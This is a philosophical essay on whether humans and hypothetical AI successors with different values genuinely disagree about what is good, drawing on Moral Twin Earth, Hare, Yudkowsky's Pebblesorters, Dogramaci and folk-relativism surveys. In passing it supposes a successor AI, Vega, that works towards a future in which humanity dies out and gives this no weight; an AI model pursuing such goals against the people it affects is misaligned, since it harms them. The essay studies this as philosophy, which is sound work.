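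Ada and Vega do not converge, by stipulation. Merli's reasons for expecting convergence give a realist little support for calling such a pair impossible, because they concern theories that draw on shared moral thought, and a human and a successor might share very little of it. Nothing in the arithmetic favours Ada's weights over Vega's, or moves someone who holds one set towards the other. If the realist instead allows that the pair is possible and says that they are talking about different subjects, she accepts the same loss of disagreement that was supposed to refute relativism.

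Merli also suggests separating the question of what is morally right from the question of what to do, giving a realist account of moral judgments and an expressivist account of the last "ought" before action. Earthlings and Twins could then speak truly about two different properties and still conflict over what to do. Klenk reports the objection that realists who explain disagreement this way are borrowing from their non-cognitivist opponents, who include the expressivists. A speaker relativist could use the same explanation, so it gives realism no advantage in the case of Ada and Vega.

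### Disagreement without shared meaning

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) reject the assumption that disagreement requires a shared concept. They defend a view like Jackson and Pettit's, on which a moral word gets its meaning from its place in a community's moral theory. Their characters are Sonya, from Earth, and Kano, from another world.

In one story, Kano seems to say that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun. Sonya is horrified and argues with him until she discovers that "conscious" means "able to speak" in his language. But he does think it is permissible to torture anything that can speak, including conscious beings that can speak, and she thinks it is not. They disagree even though they mean different things by "conscious".

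In another story, Kano and Sonya are waiting for a match that will start when it next rains. Kano sees storm clouds in the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya answers that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, but she has plainly expressed disagreement. Elliott and Isserow conclude that whether people disagree depends on what they believe, not on whether their sentences conflict.

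They then apply this to Moral Twin Earth. Sonya says giving to charity is obligatory and Kano says it is not, and by hypothesis each speaks truly in their own language. Sonya also believes people usually have especially weighty reasons to give, apart from self-interest. Kano believes they do not, because he thinks the especially weighty reasons are reasons to do what he calls "obligatory". The two can disagree about this without sharing any moral concepts, because even someone who never thought about morality could weigh reasons against each other. In general, if two moral theories connect with the rest of life in similar ways but require different actions, they are likely to conflict somewhere.

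That is a good explanation of why most disputes between communities would be about more than words, but it is less certain that it applies to Ada and Vega. Ada thinks there is strong reason to prevent F and Vega thinks there is not, so they disagree if they mean the same thing by "reason". But someone could tell a Twin Earth story about "reason" as well. Elliott and Isserow reply that the two sides' wider theories of reasons would still probably have inconsistent implications about the non-normative world, such as how people behave and what motivates them. But Ada and Vega agree about all such facts. Ada knows what motivates successors and Vega knows what motivates humans, and if either had started with a theory that implied something false about this, they would have corrected it. So the explanation applies to them only if they share the concept of a reason.

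Elliott and Isserow are more successful against a second charge from Horgan and Timmons, that communities with different moral theories could not understand each other's concepts. Anyone who understands how her own moral words connect with each other and with the world can also understand a theory that connects them differently. Ada did this when she worked out F's score using Vega's weights, so she understands what Vega means.

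### Intuitions about a foreign language

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people have the intuition but denies that it is evidence about what English moral words mean. Twin English is a foreign language that no one considering the example speaks. Putnam asked English speakers whether their own word, "water", applied to a liquid he described. Horgan and Timmons instead ask whether a word in another language means the same as an English one, and speaking English does not qualify anyone to answer that.

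Dowell supports this with facts about how children learn to talk. They learn about ten words a day, many after a single hearing, and they learn moral words early. A blind child may recognise water by its feel and taste and still talk about it successfully with people who recognise it by sight. So knowing a word seems to require only a way of keeping track of what it refers to that works often enough in the speaker's surroundings. It would be very odd if a child also had to know which similarities between her language and an imaginary one would make two words mean the same, since no one would expect that of a person who can use the word "elm".

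If Dowell is right, people's sense that Ada contradicts Vega is weak evidence that "good" means the same to both, and even weaker if successors are very unlike humans. This helps speaker relativists as much as it helps Boyd. But speaker relativists must still explain the evidence from ordinary English, such as people's readiness to retract old moral claims as mistaken, because English speakers are competent with those uses. Dowell is also concerned only with disagreement about what is true, and Ada and Vega want different futures whatever "good" means to each of them.

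### One astronaut, two planets

Sinhababu, in *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, avoids Dowell's objection by using a case with only one speaker. An astronaut wakes up after a crash, and an alien nurse explains that the astronaut comes from one of two nearly identical planets. On C-Earth, aggregate happiness regulates moral concepts, and everyone has become a consequentialist. On D-Earth, treating others as ends in themselves regulates moral concepts, and everyone has become a deontologist. The nurse asks whether it would be wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people, and the astronaut is sure that it would be.

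The nurse then returns and says that the ship came from C-Earth, so the crash must have scrambled the astronaut's moral judgment. Should the astronaut now conclude that it is right to push the man?

Sinhababu thinks not, and contrasts the case with "water". If he believed that water was H2O, and then learned that he had brain damage and that XYZ regulated his community's use of "water", he would accept that water is XYZ. Similarly, someone who remembers his friend Ben as short, but learns that a tall man has been regulating his use of "Ben", will accept that Ben is tall. Facts about what regulates these words settle what water is and whether Ben is tall, but they do not seem to settle whether pushing the man is right.

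Like Putnam's example, this one requires people only to use their own words, not to judge whether anyone disagrees or what a foreign word means. Sinhababu argues that if intuition is reliable about "water", it should be reliable here. Dowell had offered realists an alternative to Boyd's theory, based on Ruth Millikan's work. On this alternative, a word refers to what it has corresponded to when doing the job that kept it in use. The moral question would still seem open if the nurse told the astronaut that history instead. Convinced utilitarians may not share the reaction, because they already think that C-Earth is right. Sinhababu suggests a different planet for them, where "right" applies to killing strangers.

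The astronaut case is less of a problem for speaker relativists than for Boyd. Pushing the man is wrong by the astronaut's present standard, whichever planet the ship came from. Relativists who appeal to that standard therefore give the answer Sinhababu wants, but those who appeal to the code of the speaker's community do not. Those who appeal to the standard a speaker would have after better reflection need to decide whether recovering from the crash counts as better reflection or as a change of values. So the case is evidence against letting a speaker's surroundings determine what "right" refers to, but someone could accept that and still hold that Ada and Vega each speak truly.

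In Sinhababu's other case, Grim Arc, an educated person on a planet like Earth expects its old hierarchies of sex, class and race to fade from popular morality. Then politicians begin to win high office by proudly defending them. The person wonders whether these hierarchies might turn out to be the strongest influence on moral concepts across all of time. If so, the causal theory would imply that sexism, classism and racism are right. Sinhababu says that he would give up his belief that water is H2O if he learned that XYZ regulated the word "water", but that no discovery about what regulates moral terms would make him accept that sexism, classism and racism are right.

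The same could happen with successors. Suppose Vega's kind inherit English from humans and use "good" for a million years, so that their weights influence the word far more than human weights ever did. If regulation over the whole history of the language fixes what "good" refers to, Ada's statement that F is not good could turn out false just because successors outlasted humans. Boyd could reply that his theory excludes degenerate cases in which using a word does not put people in a position to learn about the property. But to exclude this case, he would have to show that the successors had distorted the use of "good" rather than improved it, which he could not do from the causal history alone.

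## Whether a successor's word means "good"

So far Vega has spoken English. A real successor might use a word of its own, or an internal signal that no human designed, and someone would have to decide how to translate it. Suppose Vega says "F is dax". If "dax" means "good", Vega seems to contradict Ada, but if it means "rich in discoveries", Ada can agree. Horgan and Timmons skip this step in Moral Twin Earth by stipulating that the Twins use "good" much as people on Earth do.

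### A word for commending

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare imagines a missionary who lands among cannibals with a grammar book that translates their most general term of commendation as "good". Hare considers the translation correct, even though the missionary commends the gentle and the cannibals commend collectors of scalps.

Hare imagined a missionary using a grammar book to translate a word used by cannibals as "good". If the book had defined the word by what the cannibals apply it to, it would have listed something like "bold and rich in scalps", and the missionary would have missed that they were praising anyone. Hare distinguished two kinds of meaning. The descriptive meaning of "good" comes from the features a group looks for in the things it calls good, and it varies from group to group. The evaluative meaning is the word's use in commending, and a translator has to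 match this meaning. Hare thought that people commend things to guide choices, their own or someone else's.

So whether "dax" means "good" depends on how Vega uses the word. We can compare Vega with Lyra, a second successor that applies "dax" to exactly the same futures.

Before it acts, Vega deliberates by asking which of its plans is dax. It also criticises successors whose plans are not dax. It once gave friendship a weight of 0, but raised the weight to 1 after thinking about futures in which discoverers had nobody to tell. If someone persuaded Vega that F was not dax, Vega would stop working towards F.

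Lyra has a monitoring routine that labels any state "dax" if it scores 50 or more on the weights 0, 1 and 9, and logs the result. Lyra's planning uses the scores directly, so deleting the routine would not change any of Lyra's choices. The best translation of "dax" is "scores at least 50 on these weights", and Ada accepts that F scores at least 50 on them. Lyra's log is therefore consistent with what Ada believes, though Lyra may be just as dangerous to Ada as Vega is.

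### Lu's three conditions

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes a threshold that would separate Vega from Lyra. Lu wants to distinguish an AI that has an ethics of its own from one that merely follows principles its designers chose. On this proposal, an AI has its own ethics if it has three capacities that work together:

- *Moral reasoning.* The AI can derive the principles it should live by, as well as apply principles that someone has given it.
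- *Moral intentionality.* It intends to do what is right according to principles it has reached through its own reasoning. A self-driving car that avoids pedestrians because of programmed rules does not meet this condition.
- *Moral reflection.* It can examine its own moral framework and revise it on finding an inconsistency. A military drone that learns to spare medics because training rewards it for doing so has not revised a framework.

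Lu defines these capacities by what a system can do and leaves open whether full moral agency also requires consciousness. To support the threshold, Lu compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo. Observers attributed Deep Blue's 1997 win over the chess champion Garry Kasparov to brute-force search and evaluation rules that humans had written. AlphaGo and its successors found new Go strategies that professionals studied, so it became natural to credit the machines with some insight into the game. Lu thinks people could likewise have good reason to credit an AI with its own morality if it developed new principles and humans could learn from its moral behaviour.

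This is a proposal about when to use a description, and it does not establish that any system meets or fails the conditions. Lu asserts that current language models are incapable of moral reasoning because they cannot work out for themselves which principles they should live by. But it would take tests of that capacity, rather than an assertion, to settle the matter.

A translator also can't use the conditions to work out what "dax" means. Each contains the word "moral", so anyone applying them must already have decided that Vega's principles are moral principles. Hare would say that they are moral if they guide Vega's choices in the right way. Philippa Foot, writing in 1958, thought more was needed. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) summarises her argument that someone who refuses to reason from ordinary facts to moral conclusions in the ways we do has not grasped our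 moral concepts. Vega knows that humanity dies out in F and gives this no weight. On Foot's view, that could be evidence that "dax" does not mean "good", however earnestly Vega deliberates with it.

### The Pebblesorters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, invented creatures that pass Hare's test and almost certainly fail Foot's. The Pebblesorters, in his *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), care above all about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. The correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters cannot explain what makes a heap correct. An early leader declared a heap of 91 correct, and his people took centuries to see that it was not (91 is 7 times 13). Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19 (103 times 19 is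 1,957).

Yudkowsky wrote the story as a warning about AI. The Pebblesorters assume that any sufficiently intelligent machine would immediately see that a heap of 8 is absurd, so they build one without worrying about which heaps it will value.

In other posts that summer, he used the same creatures to explain what "right" means. "Right" names one fixed standard, which covers things like life, happiness, freedom and exploration, and "p-right" names another. A human who says that sorting pebbles is not right and a Pebblesorter who says that it is p-right are therefore both correct, and each can accept what the other has said. For this reason, Yudkowsky denies that he is a relativist. He thinks humans really are better than Pebblesorters. Pebblesorters are p-better than humans, but that gives humans no reason to sort pebbles.

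His view differs from the simplest speaker relativism because it allows much moral disagreement among humans. He thinks that humans mostly share a moral frame of reference but know only imperfectly what their own morality implies. Two people who argue about abortion are normally arguing about one standard, and either may be wrong, just as one side was wrong about heaps of 1,957. But for Ada and Vega, his view gives the same result as speaker relativism. Both speak truly when Ada says that F is not good and Vega calls F dax.

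Yudkowsky accepts that result. In a sentence quoted in an online discussion, *Seq Rerun Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, he writes that a machine maximising paperclips and a machine maximising pencils "are not disagreeing about anything". One reader objects that the two machines disagree about what to optimise. Yudkowsky would call any conflict between them a game or a problem, and keep "disagreement" for cases in which argument could in principle bring the parties together.

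The philosopher Richard Chappell raised a more serious objection. Suppose Bob opposes abortion and Jane supports it, and no further information would change either of their minds. On Yudkowsky's view, they would mean different things by "wrong", so they would not disagree about whether abortion is wrong. Chappell thinks this misdescribes moral judgment, because people who make moral judgments are trying to match a standard outside themselves. Two people can both try to do this even if they will never agree on what the standard requires. He claims only that an intelligent being with radically different values *could* have this aim, not that every intelligent being does.

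Yudkowsky can reply that nobody can know that Bob and Jane are permanently stuck, so it is wise to assume that they are talking about the same thing. That is good advice about humans, but it doesn't help with Ada and Vega, who are permanently stuck by stipulation.

The parable also supports Chappell. The Pebblesorters' philosophers say that sorting pebbles is the only justified reason to eat, mate or take part in the economy. If we take this at face value, they have the concept of a justified reason and a bizarre theory about which reasons are justified. A human who told them that hunger is a justified reason to eat would be disagreeing with them. Yudkowsky would translate their phrase as "p-justified", which would remove the disagreement, but the story doesn't require that translation. However, Chappell has to explain how the Pebblesorters' use of a word connects it to an external standard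 of reasons and not just to prime numbers.

### Making speakers mostly right

We might use a theory of interpretation to choose between these translations. Many philosophers accept some principle of charity, on which what a creature believes depends partly on which interpretation is most favorable to it. Dogramaci examines a version he calls *Truth-Max*, on which, within certain constraints, a creature's beliefs have whatever contents make as many of them true as possible.

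To apply Truth-Max to "dax", we can compare Vega's and Ada's verdicts on the eight futures in which human continuation, friendship and discovery each rate either 0 or 10. Suppose that "good" in English means a score of 50 or more on Ada's weights. Vega and Ada agree on five of the futures and differ on those with only discovery, only human continuation, and continuation and friendship but no discovery. Vega is therefore right about five futures if "dax" means "good", and about all eight if it means a score of 50 or more on Vega's weights. Truth-Max favours the second translation, and the less a successor's values resemble human ones, the stronger the case for translating its word as something other than "good".

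Dogramaci argues that both Harman and the philosopher Sharon Street rely on this kind of charity, although neither mentions it by name. Street argues that creatures with a different evolutionary history might have thought infanticide admirable, or thought that an object's being purple was a reason to scream at it. If all these possible creatures disagree with each other, at most one group is right, and humans would need extraordinary luck to be that group, which Street compares to winning a lottery. But people can't help judging what they have reason to do, and can't regard those judgments as mostly false. Street concludes that the judgments are true relative to the values of the agent they concern. Harman reaches a similar view from the actual moral diversity among humans.

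People used to think that being a reason was a relation between a fact, an agent and an act. Relativists add a fourth term, a moral framework. Dogramaci thinks that charitable interpretation does not require this. He keeps the three-term relation and proposes that different communities' words express different relations of that kind. He calls this *conceptual diversity*. When an Aztec said that it was permissible to cut out a sacrificial victim's heart and an Egyptian denied it, they could both have spoken truly because they had different concepts of permission. Similarly, we don't need relativism to explain how the Aztecs said true things about avocados and the Egyptians said true things about olives, because they were talking about different fruits.

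Street holds that a perfectly coherent Caligula, the Roman emperor, would have no reason to stop torturing people, because his own values gave him none. Dogramaci counts it as a benefit of conceptual diversity that an English speaker can say Caligula had such a reason whatever he valued, since the sentence is not about his values. But this is an advantage only over theories that judge agents by their own standards, because a speaker relativist can also condemn Caligula by the speaker's standard.

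If conceptual diversity is right, what Ada says is still true, but she and Vega don't disagree. Horgan and Timmons thought losing such disagreements counted against a theory, but Dogramaci welcomes the loss, because without disagreement there is no lottery. He admits he has no firm intuition about whether people from radically different communities disagree.

Charity also needs limits, or nobody could ever be mistaken. Dogramaci holds that for any set of possible actions, there is a property that exactly those actions share. An interpreter could therefore find a property that made all of a bigot's moral statements true. Dogramaci blocks this by assigning concepts to whole communities, with individuals deferring to their community's usage. A racist congressman therefore means the same thing by his moral words as his critics do, and his racist moral claims are false. This works less well for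 a successor that has no community, or whose community consists of copies of itself. If every copy of Vega made the same mistake about what is dax, there would be no wider usage to show that it was a mistake.

A different kind of charity could restore the disagreement. The philosopher Robbie Williams, whom Dogramaci criticises, argues that interpretation should make people as *rational* as possible, even if it makes fewer of their beliefs true. He imagines Sally, who blames people just when she judges that they have done something "wrong". After considering many cases and discussing them with people she trusts, she has become a utilitarian. Suppose that utilitarianism is false. If her word means "wrong", many of her judgments are false, but she is still a reasonable person with a mistaken theory, so Williams concludes that her word does mean "wrong". Suzy also blames people for what she calls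 "wrong", but she applies the word directly to any failure to maximise happiness, without relying on a theory. It would be irrational to infer wrongness directly from that failure, so Williams thinks there is no definite answer to whether her word means "wrong".

Vega is like Sally in that it reached its weights by considering cases and acts on the verdicts they support. By Williams's reasoning, "dax" could mean "good" even though Ada and Vega apply the two words differently, in which case at least one of them is wrong about F.

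Dogramaci doubts that ordinary people are much like Sally, since people who eat pork chops don't first consult a theory that permits it. He also questions whether anyone could reach a false moral theory as responsibly as Sally is supposed to have. That depends on what counts as evidence for a moral belief. Dogramaci attributes to Kieran Setiya the view that the basic evidence consists of non-moral facts, such as who suffers harm. Ada and Vega know all the same non-moral facts. So if Setiya is right and they do contradict each other, at least one of them has gone against the evidence, and any fundamental disagreement requires bad reasoning on at least one side.

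### Which concept to use

Someone who accepts Dogramaci's proposal may feel that it only replaces the risk of having false moral beliefs with the risk of having the wrong moral concepts. Humans could have ended up with a moral concept that applied to screaming at purple things, and they would have used it correctly.

Matti Eklund develops this worry in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" play the same part in decisions as the English words but apply to different things. Its members may be entirely correct about what they "ought" to do, in their sense of the word, and do it, while English speakers are just as correct about what they ought to do in the English sense. Yet something still seems to be at issue between them, namely which community's concepts should guide action.

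We could avoid the problem by holding that a word's role in decisions determines what it refers to. Two words with the same role would then refer to the same property, and Eklund's second community would be impossible. If "dax" had the same role for Vega as "good" has for Ada, one of them would be mistaken about F. But the theory would have to explain how the role determines a single property when humans and successors can use words with that role to pursue such different futures.

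Dogramaci notes that Shamik Dasgupta also asks how people can know that they are using the right moral concepts. Suppose that humans use the concept of *moral status* and AIs use the concept of *shmoral status*. A being has moral status if it can suffer and shmoral status if it can revise its own goals. A human says that dogs have moral status, and an AI says that dogs lack shmoral status. They don't contradict each other, and each can learn the other's concept and agree with what the other said. But the human protects dogs and the AI does not. Even after both sides accept all the truths about moral and shmoral status, the question of which concept to use seems to remain open.

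It is hard to say what this question means. If the human asks which concept is the *right* one to use, "right" is another human word. Its meaning may favour moral status, just as the AI's corresponding word may favour shmoral status. The same happens with "should" or "better". One response is that there is no further question, only metaphors that suggest one. Eklund calls this "the complacent reaction" and is dismissive of it, but Dogramaci adopts it. He thinks that which concepts are right depends on what "right" means in the question, exactly as the right way to treat a pig does.

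This is a good reason to doubt that the question of which concept to use is about a further fact. But the human and the AI still have to decide what happens to the dog. They can't both act on their own concept if one would protect the dog and the other would use it for spare parts, so when they ask which concept to use, they may be asking what to do.

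## Experiments on disagreement with very different minds

Much of the argument so far depends on what seems natural to say about pairs like Ada and Vega. Horgan and Timmons thought people would see a real moral conflict between Earth and Moral Twin Earth, while Dogramaci had no firm intuition about communities that far apart. Since 2011, psychologists and philosophers have put similar cases to several thousand people. According to premise 3 of the argument against speaker relativism, disagreement requires exclusionary claims. If that is right, anyone who says two parties disagree should also say that at least one of them is wrong.

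### Students, warriors and Pentars

Early studies suggested that most people are objectivists. Cecilia Wainryb and her colleagues, for example, told children about two girls, one who thought it was okay to hit and kick other children and one who thought it wasn't. All the five- and seven-year-olds, and 94 percent of the nine-year-olds, said that only one of the girls could be right.

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that people gave such answers because the two parties were so alike. If two Americans disagree about whether January is a winter month, almost anyone will say one of them is wrong, but if an American and an Australian disagree about it, both may be right.

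The researchers described two acts to 223 students at Baruch College in New York. Horace finds his youngest child extremely unattractive and therefore kills him. Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. In both cases a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. Depending on the version, this other person was Sam, an ordinary student at the same college; a Mamilon, from an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture; or a Pentar. Pentars are extraterrestrials who have no interest in friendship or love and mainly want to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

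On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), the students rated the statement that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. When the other party was a Pentar, students tended to say that both could be right, even about killing a child. Contextualists who take a speaker's standard from the speaker's culture could have predicted this pattern.

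The same researchers ran five more studies to test other explanations. American students might think it rude to call a foreign culture wrong, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 151 students in Singapore. The averages fell in the same order, but the differences barely reached statistical significance. Another 61 students, in Charleston, South Carolina, rated all three pairs side by side and still rated them differently, averaging 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7.

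Participants' answers depended on who was judging the act, and it made no overall difference whether Horace and Dylan were American or Algerian. This counts against the idea that participants were applying the standard of whoever performed the act, as in relativism about agents.

To check whether people would accept that a Mamilon could be right about anything, the researchers gave some students at Duke University factual disputes, in which the Mamilon believed that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. Average agreement that "at least one must be wrong" was 5.5 for these disputes, but only 3.3 for moral disputes, such as whether a man may rob the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday.

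Students might also have taken "wrong" to mean "unreasonable". In the last study, some participants rated whether at least one belief must be incorrect, and others rated whether at least one party must lack a good reason for their belief. The averages for moral disputes were 2.9 for "incorrect" and 4.4 for "no good reason", while those for factual disputes were 4.7 and 3.0. Participants evidently distinguished truth from justification. Oddly, they were more willing to accept that the Mamilon had a true moral belief than that the Mamilon had a good reason for it.

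### Disagreement without error

Participants in these studies were not asked whether the student and the Pentar *disagreed*. Khoo and Knobe (2018) added that question in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*. In their story, one character says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong. Jim overhears and answers, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." The first speaker is again a student, a member of an Amazonian tribe or an extraterrestrial, depending on the version.

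In the first experiment, with 248 people, some participants rated whether at least one judgment must be incorrect, and others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No". The second experiment, with 521 people, removed "No" from Jim's reply because the word might be a poor test of disagreement. Participants instead rated the statement that the two disagree.

| Jim contradicts | "No" is appropriate (exp. 1) | At least one is incorrect (exp. 1) | They disagree (exp. 2) | At least one is incorrect (exp. 2) |
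|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| A tribesman | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| An extraterrestrial | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.2 |

People were about as willing to say that Jim disagreed with an extraterrestrial as with a fellow human, but with the extraterrestrial they were much less sure that at least one of them had to be incorrect. This gap does not appear in every dispute with an extraterrestrial. In a third experiment, with 299 people, an extraterrestrial claimed that Napoleon always went into battle on a helicopter, and Jim replied that Napoleon never did. The average ratings were 5.6 for "No" being an appropriate reply and 5.2 for at least one of them being incorrect, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the stabbing, the averages were 5.1 and 3.7.

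Everyone accepts that some disagreements involve no exclusionary claims. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", neither has claimed anything that could be false. Defenders of premise 3 can set such cases aside because "Dylan did something wrong", unlike these suggestions, looks like an ordinary statement. They can argue that exclusionary claims best explain why people who make opposite moral statements disagree. Khoo and Knobe answer that people recognise the disagreement even where they doubt that the claims are exclusionary, so something else must explain it. They suggest that the speakers are making incompatible proposals about which norms their conversation should adopt.

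The results also support premise 4, that Ada and Vega disagree. The linguistic evidence for that premise came from conversations between humans, but in these experiments people readily say that a human disagrees with a creature whose values are at least as strange as Vega's.

But the evidence against premise 3 is weaker than it may look. An average of 4.2 is only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, so participants in the second experiment were divided about the extraterrestrial rather than convinced that both sides could be right. Even when both speakers were students, agreement with "they disagree" was 0.6 higher than agreement with "at least one must be incorrect", which suggests that the first statement is easier to accept. The gap grew to 1.6 for the extraterrestrial, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance.

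Moreover, each participant answered only one of the two questions, so no one had to say both that Jim and the extraterrestrial disagree and that both may be correct. Some people might take back one answer if they saw the two together. Finally, Khoo and Knobe studied the activity of disagreeing, which Ada and Vega may never engage in.

### A film or a restaurant

Kürthy, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer (2023), in *It's common sense*, point out another way to defend the link between disagreement and conflicting beliefs. Even if what Jim and the extraterrestrial say is compatible, participants may assume that the two have *other* conflicting beliefs, for instance about which norms their conversation ought to adopt. Incompatible proposals alone don't seem to be enough for disagreement. If Roger and Serena are playing tennis and each proposes that the other give up, they want different things, but we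 wouldn't normally say they disagree.

They therefore invented a case with no conflicting beliefs. Buba and Kiki live in a community that despises indecision. When two options seem equally good, its members arbitrarily pick one and form an intention to pursue it, while still believing the options are equally good. Buba and Kiki have decided to spend the evening together and think a film and a restaurant would be equally good. Buba arbitrarily picks the film and Kiki the restaurant, and each announces that they are willing to do only that.

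The researchers preregistered both studies, recording their plans in advance. In the first, 357 people passed the comprehension checks. Of these, 203 accepted that Buba and Kiki had different intentions but had not changed their view of the options, and 85 percent of those 203 said that Buba and Kiki disagreed about how to spend the evening.

A critic suggested that Buba might have come to believe that they *should* see the film, even if it was no better than the restaurant. So in the second study the story stated that neither friend thought they should pursue one option over the other. Among the 300 participants who accepted this and recognised the different intentions, 82 percent still saw a disagreement. Participants who thought the friends' beliefs had changed were less likely to see a disagreement, though they should have been more likely to if disagreement had to rest on beliefs.

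This is better evidence against premise 3 than the Pentar results, because the story rules out the obvious conflicting beliefs. But many participants did not accept the story. In the first study, two in five did not deny that the friends had changed their view of the options, and the main result excludes them. The researchers also concede that Buba and Kiki are planning together, and that disagreement is harder to find between people who plan independently. Ada and Vega have no joint plan, although only one future will happen.

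### What did the Pentar think had happened?

A Pentar who calls the stabbing permissible may not know what stabbing does to people. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that many participants assumed this. If the Pentar imagines a harmless or consensual act while the student imagines an assault, both can be right without relativism being true, because they are judging different acts.

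The researchers first repeated the original experiment with about 600 people and got a similar pattern, with averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. Then they asked whether participants had assumed that the person who found the act permissible understood that Americans don't like to be killed, or that the passer-by did not want to be stabbed. Agreement averaged 5.7 for the American, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. Participants who assumed more understanding were also more likely to say that at least one party must be mistaken. This was only a correlation, and the Pentar still scored about 1.1 points below the American after the researchers allowed for these assumptions.

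A later experiment, with 238 people, varied the alien's understanding directly. In its scenario, an American student named Sam thinks it was wrong to stab an innocent person who did not consent, and an alien named Velvet thinks it was not. Participants could answer that only Sam was correct, that both were correct, or that there was no truth of the matter.

| Velvet's psychology | Only Sam is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
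|---|---|---|---|
| Feels pain and friendship; understands that humans mind being stabbed | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Feels neither; understands that humans mind being stabbed | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Feels neither; does not understand this | 48% | 34% | 18% |

Velvet's understanding made a large difference to participants' answers, and Velvet's feelings made very little. Vega knows every fact that Ada knows, so it resembles the alien who understands, whether or not it feels anything. In that alien's case, at least 70 percent of participants thought that only the human was correct. We may therefore learn little about fundamental disagreement from the original Pentar results.

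The criticism also applies to Khoo and Knobe's experiment, which used the same stabbing and the same kind of alien. If participants thought the alien had misunderstood what Dylan did, they could say that the two disagreed, in the sense of having an argument, and also that both might be correct about the act each had in mind. Sousa and colleagues did not ask whether Sam and Velvet disagreed, so their experiment does not show whether the gap would remain once the alien understood. The criticism does not apply to the Buba and Kiki studies, because both friends know exactly what the options are.

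Sousa and colleagues conclude that people are objectivists about harmful acts they regard as unjust. But we would also expect people to answer "only Sam is correct" if they judged both thoughts by their own standard, as assessor relativism says they should. In another of their studies, a Mamilon kills his healthy child because he finds the child unattractive, and an outsider calls this "inherently wrong", whatever the prevailing cultural norms. Ninety-two percent of participants said the outsider was correct. This is better evidence of objectivism because the outsider's statement is more explicit, though a relativist whose own standard condemns such killings everywhere could agree with most of it.

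### What the answers measure

Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, argues that most of these experiments do not measure belief in objective morality. Suppose two Americans argue about which side of the road to drive on in the United States. Only one of them is right, but convention determines which one. In the same way, a relativist who thinks that a culture's norms settle what is wrong would agree with the children in Wainryb's study, since the two girls presumably share a culture. Beebe thinks the questions are still useful for measuring whether people think two claims exclude each other.

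Understood this way, the answers vary a lot. People are more likely to say that someone must be mistaken when they themselves have strong opinions on the issue, when they think their society agrees about it, and when it concerns wrongdoing rather than good conduct. The dispute about F is over whether an unfamiliar future would be good, and many people would have no settled opinion about that. They might therefore be more willing to say that Ada and Vega could both be right than the results about stabbing suggest.

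Beebe argues that contextualism explains this variation best. Consistent objectivists would always say that one party is wrong, while people who thought moral claims merely reported the speaker's attitudes would never say so. Beebe also argues against MacFarlane's view, on which people would judge both claims by their own standard. Since every participant's own culture condemns random stabbing, participants would then say that at least one claim was false no matter how strange the other speaker was. But they agreed with that statement less when the other speaker was a Mamilon or a Pentar.

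This last argument depends on the effect that Sousa and colleagues challenged later the same year. If the effect comes largely from assumptions about what the alien understood, it is much weaker evidence against assessor relativism. The variation between issues remains, but Beebe grants that assessor relativism can explain some of it. For example, people whose own standard gives no clear answer may think that neither claim is true or false.

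Some people may say "both can be correct" to be polite. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, propose that this answer signals tolerance, and that people may be more willing to show tolerance towards distant cultures and aliens than towards their neighbours. They found that people regarded someone who gave this answer as more tolerant. A group of 352 participants chose "both can be correct" more often when trying to impress someone who disagreed with them than when trying to impress someone who agreed.

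But in that experiment, the researchers told people to make a good impression. In the next one, 1,094 people gave their own views, and some first learned that a future participant who agreed or disagreed with them would evaluate their answers. This had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that people may not have cared what an anonymous stranger thought of them, but it remains uncertain whether signalling affects the answers people ordinarily give. The researchers also find the criticism by Sousa and colleagues convincing, which leaves a smaller Pentar effect for signalling to explain. And they take seriously the worry that many participants do not understand such questions as researchers intend.

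### An AI in the alien's place

A brief search found no study that puts an AI in the Pentar's place and examines whether it and a human disagree or could both be right. The nearest experiments concern AI's influence on people's moral judgments. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment on how advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five affected people's own judgments. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) includes interviews with people who had taken part in an experiment on moral questions with either a group of humans or an AI model. One interviewee thought the AI's opinion differed from theirs because it was not fully trained yet.

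That remark suggests why aliens may be a poor guide to how people would judge AIs. People might say an AI is mistaken because they see its unusual moral verdict as a fault in a product, not because they are objectivists. Others might deny that there is any disagreement because they think an AI has no moral views of its own. A good test would make clear that the AI understands all the facts, works as intended and acts on its verdict, and would put both questions to the same people.

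### Meaning and moral truth

Even a perfect survey would leave much of the dispute unresolved. Khoo and Knobe compare their method to a study of the word "here". If a person in one place says "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second", and a person somewhere else says "The speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second", people who think that light travels at the same speed everywhere will say that one of the two must be wrong. People who think its speed varies will say that neither has to be. Both groups may understand "here" perfectly well, but we can't learn how fast light travels from their answers.

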